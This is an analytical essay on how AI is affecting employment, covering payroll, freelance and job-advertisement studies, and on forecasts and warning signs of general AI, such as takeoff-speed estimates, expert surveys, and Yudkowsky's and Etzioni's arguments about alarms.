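Usage data show what people do with AI, while exposure scores show only what they could do with it. Anthropic's Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks. Its first edition, in February 2025, found that people used AI for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations, and for at least three-quarters of the tasks in only about 4%. By January 2026 the 36% had risen to 49%, but the later figure pools data from all editions, so it still counts tasks for which people tried AI once and gave up.

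Usage is also very concentrated. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) analysed conversations from November 2025. The ten most common tasks, about 0.05% of those in O*NET, made up nearly a quarter of consumer conversations and almost a third of businesses' automated requests. Much of this was writing and correcting code. People use AI for at least some of the work in about half of occupations, but for much of the work in very few.

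These figures also count tasks rather than workers. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analysed over 800,000 messages from American ChatGPT users. Of the messages about tasks specific to some occupation, 43.5% concerned an occupation other than the user's. When a shop owner asks a chatbot to review a lease, the data include a legal task even though no lawyer has used AI. A lawyer may still lose a client as a result, and that loss would not appear in a study of law firms' use of AI.

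Actual use of AI is well below theoretical exposure. Anthropic compares the two by occupation and puts theoretical exposure at 94% of tasks in computing and mathematics and 90% in office administration. Conversation data also provide little information about what happens after a chat ends. For its June edition, Anthropic (2026) therefore began surveying users about how AI was changing their work and opportunities.

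### Young workers

The most closely watched evidence on employment comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, mainly using the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed of five occupation groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups.

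Earlier versions of the study reported gaps of 13% and then 16%, using a statistical model that adjusted for events at individual firms. By the current, simpler measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. It has widened by four percentage points since then, not the six that a comparison with the original 13% would suggest.

The gap comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations were no more likely than before to leave or lose their jobs. Employment fell most where people use Claude to do tasks for them, with no similar pattern where they mainly use it to help them do the tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained from practice, which would explain why beginners are affected first.

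Removing computer occupations hardly changes the effect, so it isn't limited to programmers. But young people's employment still grew in about 30% of the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with about 60% of the least exposed fifth.

The authors don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap between the most exposed fifth of occupations and the least exposed is 18 percentage points, but it shrinks to nine after adjusting for the share of each occupation's workers who have degrees. It is hard to say which figure is better. If AI replaces what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect, but if something else has hurt graduates, the unadjusted figure overstates AI's effect.

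Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. Since mid-2020 their relative position has fallen by about 30 points, but 13 of those points only reversed the boom. The payroll sample may also be unusual. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 in a large government survey, and chance could explain the survey gap. The effect is probably in the reported direction, but nationally it could be much smaller than 19%.

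In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations and found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in those where Claude use was high. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, found little difference in base salaries. Edlich and Slok detected no effect on employment, but this is compatible with job losses among beginners, which would barely show in an occupation's total. The largest wage declines were among service workers and the lowest paid, with no significant effect on top earners, so if they are right, AI has so far done less damage in the highly paid professions than in other work.

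### Freelancers

Freelance markets should react faster than offices because a client can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes an early study of 1.4 million listings from July 2021 to July 2023. After ChatGPT's release, demand for work that seemed easy to automate fell 21% relative to work that depends on manual skills.

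Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork through 2.26 million contracts, from January 2021 to March 2026. They gave each of 102 kinds of work an exposure score, such as 0.02 for photography, 0.20 for accounting and 0.80 for legal translation. After ChatGPT's release, contracts in the most exposed work fell by 7.0% relative to work with no exposure, and by 9.6% in the final year of the data.

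The fall for translation is surprisingly small, given how much of the work AI can do. The sample may understate the fall because it leaves out anyone who had closed their account by March 2026. The study also assumes that the effect rises linearly with exposure. On that assumption, accountants would have lost about 1.8% of their contracts, but this figure is calculated from the assumed relationship, not measured separately for accountants. A large fall in a few kinds of work and none in the rest could produce a similar average.

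Siddiq and Zhang mainly studied how clients choose freelancers. In work exposed to AI, freelancers' education, experience and ratings became less useful for predicting who got hired, and price became more useful. Clients may have decided that, with AI's help, a cheap freelancer is nearly as good as an expensive one. If so, highly qualified people could lose work even though AI can't replace them.

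Exposure to AI doesn't always reduce demand, however. On online freelance markets, ChatGPT reduced work and earnings for translators but increased them for web developers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours.

### Companies exposed to agents

Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, used share prices to estimate which companies AI agents affect. They measured weekly agent use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to over 400 AI models. For each company, they estimated how much its share price tended to rise when agent use grew faster, after allowing for movements in the market as a whole. They then compared these estimates with 34.8 million later job advertisements from 1,784 listed companies.

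A score one standard deviation higher predicted 2.1% lower growth in advertisements over the next six months and 3.2% lower growth over nine. The difference was larger after Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a much better coding agent, in September 2025. Over the following six months, companies that had scored one standard deviation higher before the release had 4.7% lower growth. Advertisements at higher-scoring and lower-scoring companies had not diverged significantly before the release, which makes it more likely that agents contributed to the difference.

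As in the payroll data, beginners did worse. After allowing for companies' exposure to AI in general, the decline was 4.5% for non-senior jobs and 0.4% for senior jobs, though the senior figure could easily have been zero. These figures compare companies with each other and don't measure total job losses. Over nine months, advertisements grew by about 7% in the 25% of companies with the lowest scores and fell by about 1% in the 25% with the highest.

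The estimates after the release of Claude Code 2.0 were negative in all five broad groups of occupations.

| Occupations | Difference in growth of advertisements over six months |
|---|---|
| Production, transport and moving materials | −2.8% |
| Sales and office | −2.7% |
| Management, business, science and arts | −2.3% |
| Service | −1.8% |
| Construction, maintenance and natural resources | −0.1% |

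Borri and colleagues conclude that the effect is widespread. But advertisements for production and transport jobs fell as much as those for office jobs, which is odd because software agents can't do physical work such as loading lorries. The ratings by Eloundou and colleagues also didn't predict which advertisements would disappear. Companies with high scores may have slowed their hiring in general, perhaps because of a change in their prospects that investors had also noticed. The study is good evidence that hiring slowed at these companies, but much weaker evidence that agents were doing the work in the jobs they stopped advertising.

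### Many professions or a few?

The payroll and job-advertisement studies both suggest small effects spread over many kinds of work, mostly in entry-level jobs. We would expect this pattern early on if the joint-arrival claim were true, but also if AI did the easiest third of the work in every profession and then got stuck on a different bottleneck task in each. A general slump in graduate hiring would produce much the same pattern.

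The data are also too coarse to show the order in which AI affects the professions. Combined figures for a fifth of all occupations, or for a group that includes management, science and the arts, can hide a collapse in one profession and a boom in another. Separate figures for each profession, split by seniority, would help. If experienced accountants, lawyers and engineers all started losing work within a few years of one another, that would be far better evidence that AI masters these professions at about the same time than a shortage of junior jobs would be.

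### Why employment is a poor measure of capability

We couldn't infer AI's abilities from employment data alone, even if we had perfect data on every profession. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which covers 921 occupations, gives several reasons an occupation can survive when AI can do many of its tasks. Customers may want to deal with a person, institutions may need someone to hold accountable, and lower prices may increase demand.

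Demand alone can reverse the result. Suppose AI takes over 40% of a profession's work and prices fall by the same 40%. If e is the elasticity of demand (roughly, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%), then

employment afterwards / employment before = 0.6^(1 − e).

For the same AI ability, employment falls by 23% if the elasticity is 0.5 and rises by 67% if it is 2.

Adoption also depends on rules, as it does in radiology, and on the cost of an agent's failed attempts. It can change very fast. Agents' share of the text processed through OpenRouter rose from 8.5% in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later. Better models explain some of that growth, but new software, falling prices and changing habits probably contributed, and employment data can't separate these causes.

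A profession can also shrink while AI does only part of its work. Suppose a law firm has five juniors who each spend 60% of their time on research and first drafts. If AI takes over those tasks and the firm has no extra work, two juniors can do everything that remains, so the firm can cut three jobs even though AI can't do any of them in full.

Firms may cut hiring before AI can do the work. A law firm trains juniors at a loss because some of them will become valuable in five or ten years. If the partners expect AI to do the work these juniors would do later, they may hire fewer now, even if that forecast turns out to be wrong.

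## Timelines and warning signs

If AI masters programming first, forecasters' estimates of how long it will then take to do a lawyer's whole job range from a few months to several decades. A law firm that stops training juniors is betting on when that will happen. The length of the gap also determines how useful the first success is as a warning, because society could retrain people and rewrite licensing laws in twenty years but not in six months.

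### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how much time will pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. The report, which Tom Davidson wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is one of the most detailed attempts to estimate this gap.

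*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* compares AI systems by the effective compute needed to train them. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as computing power, so a method that reaches the same ability with half the computation doubles effective compute, just as buying twice as many chips would. The summary's best guess is that AI able to do all tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. It interpolates for systems in between.

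If effective compute grew tenfold every year, developers would cover that distance in four years. At fourfold a year, they would need between six and seven. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports Davidson's own estimate as about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. That requires effective compute to grow more than twentyfold a year on average. Davidson expects such fast growth because AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work can already help with AI research, and each improvement lets it help more. The transition would take longer if AI stayed bad at research until late, and less time if it mastered research early.

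Davidson's gap is between shares of tasks, and the gap between professions could be much shorter. If each job consists of 20 independent tasks, the share of jobs AI can automate rises from 10% to 90% as the share of tasks it can do rises from 89% to 99.5%. If every extra percentage point of tasks multiplies the compute requirement by the same factor, that rise requires only about 3.3 times as much effective compute, which takes about six months at tenfold growth a year. The weakest assumption is the one about the last few percentage points, which may need far more compute than the others, or something that compute can't provide, such as records of how thousands of clients fared after taking a lawyer's advice.

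### From automated coding to everything else

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, explicitly names coding as the first profession for AI to master. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define an Automated Coder as AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their August forecasts assumed that AI progress would be as fast as technically feasible.

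| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

One of their methods extrapolates from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, an "uplift" of 2. He thinks the part of the uplift above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. Growing that part from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. If the doubling time were ten months, the date would be early 2030. The five-month figure is based partly on surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated how much AI speeds them up, and programmers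 have misjudged this badly before.

The project's other milestone is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The three forecasters are much less sure of the time between the two milestones. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead adjusted his simulations by drawing a maximum gap at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. He did this to allow for AI speeding up chip design and production, which the group's model leaves out. In a quarter of the simulations he also set a minimum of six months, in case research has slow steps that nobody has thought of. *AI 2027* goes from full coding automation to superintelligence within a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would stretch that year to about 18 months,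 from late 2027 to the middle of 2029.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues sharply revised their forecasts in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of so large a speed-up by November was less than 4%. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Anyone who holds both views expects the work of accountants and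 lawyers to become automatable within months of AI research.

This is the strongest form of the claim that AI will master different professions at about the same time, and it depends almost entirely on which profession AI masters first. If that were radiology, the same forecasters would have no reason to expect AI to master law by the end of the year.

The evidence for it is thin, though. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3. At 1.3, AI's own contribution would be only about 1.2, which Lifland and colleagues consider plausible for May, so little would have changed since the spring. The group's dates also move a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* records that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April, and by August it was November 2027. A two-year shift in eight months may be a sensible response to fast-moving evidence,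 but it makes the exact month too unstable for the partners of a law firm to plan around.

### What researchers say when asked

Surveys of AI researchers give much longer gaps. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports on a 2016 survey of 352 researchers. On average, they gave AI a 50% chance of matching truck drivers by 2027, retail salespeople by 2031 and surgeons by 2053. The first and last of these dates are 26 years apart, and the researchers put the automation of all occupations 122 years away.

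Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption.

| Survey | Every task: 10% chance | Every task: 50% chance | Every occupation: 10% chance | Every occupation: 50% chance |
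|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The 69-year gap between 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations can't be a real forecast. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation, or very nearly. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the difference. Respondents may have considered adoption despite instructions to ignore it, or pictured more physical work when they read "occupation". Those asked about occupations had also just estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Considering specific jobs may make people notice obstacles they overlook when thinking about tasks in general.

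A second framing effect is nearly as serious. Some respondents gave the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do "every task", and their answers averaged 17 years. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. A ten-year gap between law and accounting would be smaller than the difference caused by the question's wording.

The researchers also got the order of automation wrong. The jobs they named as likely to be among the last automated were most often in computing and mathematics, ahead of science, healthcare and management. They thought AI would be able to wire a new house in 17 years but would need 27 years to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, which it did in three years.

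Respondents' views on automated research suggest how far their dates could move. Grace and colleagues asked them about the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought the argument was about as likely as not to be broadly right. If it is, and AI research is automated early, progress that would have taken 69 years would take less than seven. But respondents gave only a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of machines mastering every task, so most of them don't seem to have expected anything like the AI Futures Project's timetable.

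The most careful recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists answered in April and May 2026, and the institute published the results in June. The median expert's date for AGI was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median for superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, was 2047.

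Those dates assume that AGI comes before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the date with an even chance moves later, to roughly 2057, when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). The panellists were also predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after it does. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had earlier criticised this kind of wording, and the institute revised a report in response. The definition is lenient in one respect, since AI could miss a tenth of the tasks in every occupation and still qualify. In a job with 20 tasks, that could leave two bottleneck tasks for a person to do.

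The institute's survey gives no date for the first profession, but its software forecasts come close. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If we take this as a rough sign that AI is mastering programming, the panel expects about 20 years between programming and the rest. An expert who became convinced that AI would take over AI research in 2027, and that ideas limit AI progress more than chips or data do, would have to cut most of those 20 years. An expert who thinks AI can't master the remaining professions without data from courts and hospitals could leave the 2050 date almost unchanged.

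The panel's record so far suggests that its dates for the early milestones are too late. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to reach 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the benchmark's questions soon after the survey closed. In *Hurtling through 2026*, Planned Obsolescence decided by early March that its January prediction about software tasks for the year was too conservative. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

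The institute and Planned Obsolescence described missed forecasts in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the work. Those misses don't necessarily mean that 2050 is too late as well. If forecasters were wrong only about such fields, the forecast for the first profession should move earlier and the forecast for the last should stay where it is, which makes the gap between them longer.

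### What one success is worth

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is general, and that a general system would have a 90% chance of mastering some profession. The system then masters it. How much this should change their mind depends on how likely a narrow system would have been to do the same. If a narrow one would succeed 60% of the time, then

P(general | success) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 = 27%.

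| Chance that a narrow AI would succeed | Chance that the AI is general, after it succeeds |
|---|---|
| 90% | 20% |
| 60% | 27% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 5% | 82% |

Professions with easily checked results belong near the top of this table. Ease of checking also matters within software engineering. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's time horizon is about 20 times longer on programming tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's tasks, and that a factor well above 100 is plausible. Its author had expected a factor of four. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, horizons are two or three times shorter than on METR's. These figures imply that AI's time horizon is 40 to 60 times longer on the easily checked tasks than on the companies' tasks. An observer who saw only the easily checked tasks could easily think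 that AI had mastered the profession.

Failures are evidence too, but people tend to leave them out. Suppose someone raises their estimate that an AI is general from 20% to 27% after seeing it do brilliant mathematics. The AI then fails at ordinary office work, which a general system would manage 90% of the time and a narrow one 30%. The failure is seven times as likely if the AI is narrow (70% against 10%), so the estimate should drop to about 5%. GPT-6 Astra's record looks similar, with superb mathematics but office work that Epoch AI's staff would send back. If Epoch's standards are so high that even a general system would fail its test 40% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 18%, still below the original 20%.

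The numbers are invented, and people can reasonably disagree about all of them, but any reasonable estimate has to include the probability that a narrow system could do the same work. Someone who says that AI must be general because it does expert work has in effect set that probability close to zero.

### No agreed alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the risks of advanced AI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event will make everyone agree that general AI is close. He begins with a 1960s experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke drift into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When two people working for the experimenters were also in the room and ignored it, only 10% of students did.

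In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky interprets the students' inaction as fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is poor evidence of fire, and he points out in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?* that smoke under a door is better evidence. The alarm still solves the students' problem because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by walking out.

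Yudkowsky thinks AI has no such alarm, and that experts' sense of how far away it is can't replace one. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Yudkowsky concludes that key technologies often still seem decades off, even to leading scientists, five years before they arrive. One MetaFilter reader objected that AI has had the opposite problem, because people had been saying it was ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. That is a fair criticism of the examples, since anyone can collect inventions that arrived earlier or later than expected. But the main argument still holds, because if experts have been wrong in both directions, their estimates are even less reliable as a warning.

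The years since 2017 have mostly supported him. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists achievements that people had proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving. AI reached them without any general agreement that AGI was close. The page's example of a possible alarm is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, if people agreed beforehand on what it meant. AI reached gold-medal level in 2025 without such an agreement. Mastery of a whole profession would probably also change few minds, with some people calling it AGI and others pointing to the parts of the job that only people still did.

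Nobody can yet test Yudkowsky's claim that agreement will come too late to be useful. A shift in opinion can matter without being unanimous. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing led every forecaster at the AI Futures Project to revise their forecasts within weeks, but they already had a model in which that number was important. Most experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect AGI around 2050, and they might interpret the same number as one company having a good year.

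### Etzioni's canaries

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, took the opposite view in a 2020 article for *MIT Technology Review*, arguing that we would get warnings, like canaries in a coal mine. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post about the article, lists four of them. He thought that a machine passing the full Turing test, in which it must pass for a person in conversation, would come too late to be a warning, so he proposed limited versions of the test. His example was the Winograd schema, a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where the machine must work out what "it" refers to.

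| Canary | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI formulates learning problems by itself | Partly. Agents set up and run experiments, but are poor at choosing them and at judging the results |
| Fully self-driving cars | Largely. Driverless taxis carry the public in several cities, within chosen areas and with some remote advice |
| AI doctors | Not as a whole job. Narrow systems read some scans about as well as specialists |
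| Limited Turing tests, such as Winograd schemas | Yes. Language models passed 90% on the original set in 2019 |

Etzioni's last warning sign, or "canary", had already appeared before his article came out. A commenter on *Response to Oren Etzioni* noticed how fast scores on Winograd schemas were rising at the time, and argued that they were a weaker test than they looked because developers can train for such a rigid format. Human-level accuracy on them would impress the commenter much less than passing a Turing test set by an expert at tripping machines up. Even the ordinary Turing test has since been passed. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5 picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. By Etzioni's reasoning, that result should have come too late to serve as a warning, yet GPT-4.5 was nowhere near able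 to do most professional work.

Driving and Winograd schemas failed as warning signs because, as the Bayesian table would suggest, a system built only for either task had a good chance of succeeding at it. Formulating learning problems is a better warning sign, because AI that could decide what to learn and arrange its own training could enter fields that no developer had prepared it for. However, researchers would find it the hardest item on Etzioni's list to score.

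His argument also requires that a warning sign, once it appears, leave ample time to prepare. Driverless taxis, if they were a warning sign at all, have given years of notice. An Automated Coder might give 18 months, or much less on the November forecasts. The signs most closely connected to general AI are likely to leave the least time to respond.

### Better signs

A good sign of general capability is a result that a general system would probably achieve and a narrow one probably wouldn't. The clearest example is one model succeeding in several unlike professions without tailored training in any of them. Suppose a narrow system has a 30% chance of success in each of three professions, say surveying, pharmacy and family law, and a general one has a 90% chance. If the three results are independent, success in all of them raises a 20% prior probability that the system is general to 87%. If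 the developer bought training data for all three, success in one nearly guarantees success in the others, so all three successes provide little more evidence than one, which would raise the probability to 43%.

Outsiders should pick the test's professions at random from O*NET after training has finished, and include small ones that AI companies have no commercial reason to target. The developer should disclose what specialised data it used. The model should then do the work for months, for clients who change their minds. No published test comes close to this, though running such a test would cost far less than training a frontier model.

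Other signs would probably appear earlier:

| Sign | Why a narrow AI is less likely to show it | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| AI's lead on easily checked tasks shrinks | Narrow training widens the lead | Time horizons about 20 times longer on easily checked programming |
| An agent starts a new job badly and becomes good at it within months | Its developer can't have taught it that employer's work | Models learn one board game almost as fast as people |
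| Fixing one weakness improves work in many professions at once | Separate skills would need separate fixes | Some hints that poor self-checking is a shared weakness |
| AI speeds up AI research more each quarter | A narrow AI could show this too, but it would bring general AI closer | About 1.7-fold at Anthropic, on an uncertain estimate |

Average scores and single numbers such as the jaggedness index are unreliable because they can improve while a model's worst abilities do not. Results on a model's weakest abilities are more informative than results on its strongest.

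*Canaries in Technology Mines*, by Cremer and Whittlestone, proposes a more systematic way to choose warning signs. Experts name milestones on the way to transformative AI, then work together to map which depend on which. The canaries are the milestones that several others depend on. This favours abilities over achievements. For example, learning on the job would qualify if AI needs it to master law, nursing and engineering, but winning a mathematics prize wouldn't. The method works only if the experts' map is right, and in 2023 AI researchers expected computing and mathematics to be among the last fields to be automated. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) also calls for the public to have a say in how governments respond to the signs, which makes it harder for one group to dismiss an inconvenient result.

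dw2blog's *Canary signals* recommends choosing signs in advance to make one's view of the future falsifiable. A person names something they don't expect to happen and agrees to think again if it does. A sceptic could commit now to changing their mind if one model passes the surveying, pharmacy and family-law test by 2028. Someone who expects general AI in 2027 could name the month when they would reconsider if it hadn't arrived. These commitments wouldn't produce Yudkowsky's fire alarm, but they would make it more embarrassing to ignore the evidence.

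### Waiting too long for generality

All these signs are meant to keep people from mistaking a narrow system for a general one. Waiting for generality before worrying about danger is the opposite mistake, and it could be worse. A commenter on an AI Impacts post about the 2023 survey argues that AI could kill everyone before it can do every task or every occupation, so the dates predicted for those milestones are a poor guide to when AI will become dangerous. Lesser harms don't require generality either, since a system could break into hospital networks without being able to comfort a patient.

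Hacking shows how quickly AI can gain a single ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, is far better at it than the previous model, even though Moonshot tried to limit that skill. AI research may be the most dangerous narrow skill. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow down before they build a superhuman AI researcher, because they think no company is on track to make one safe and that China could probably steal the training method. They forecast that such a researcher would arrive before AI could do every white-collar job.

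A government needs two sets of thresholds. For retraining workers or redesigning licensing, it makes sense to ask how general AI is. For hacking, biological weapons and automated AI research, the threshold should be the ability itself, and a model that crosses it should trigger precautions even if it isn't broadly capable. The probability that justifies action also differs. People leave a building when a fire alarm goes off, even if a fire is unlikely, because leaving takes only ten minutes. Closing a law school is much more disruptive, and a 27% chance that AI is general is a poor reason to do it.
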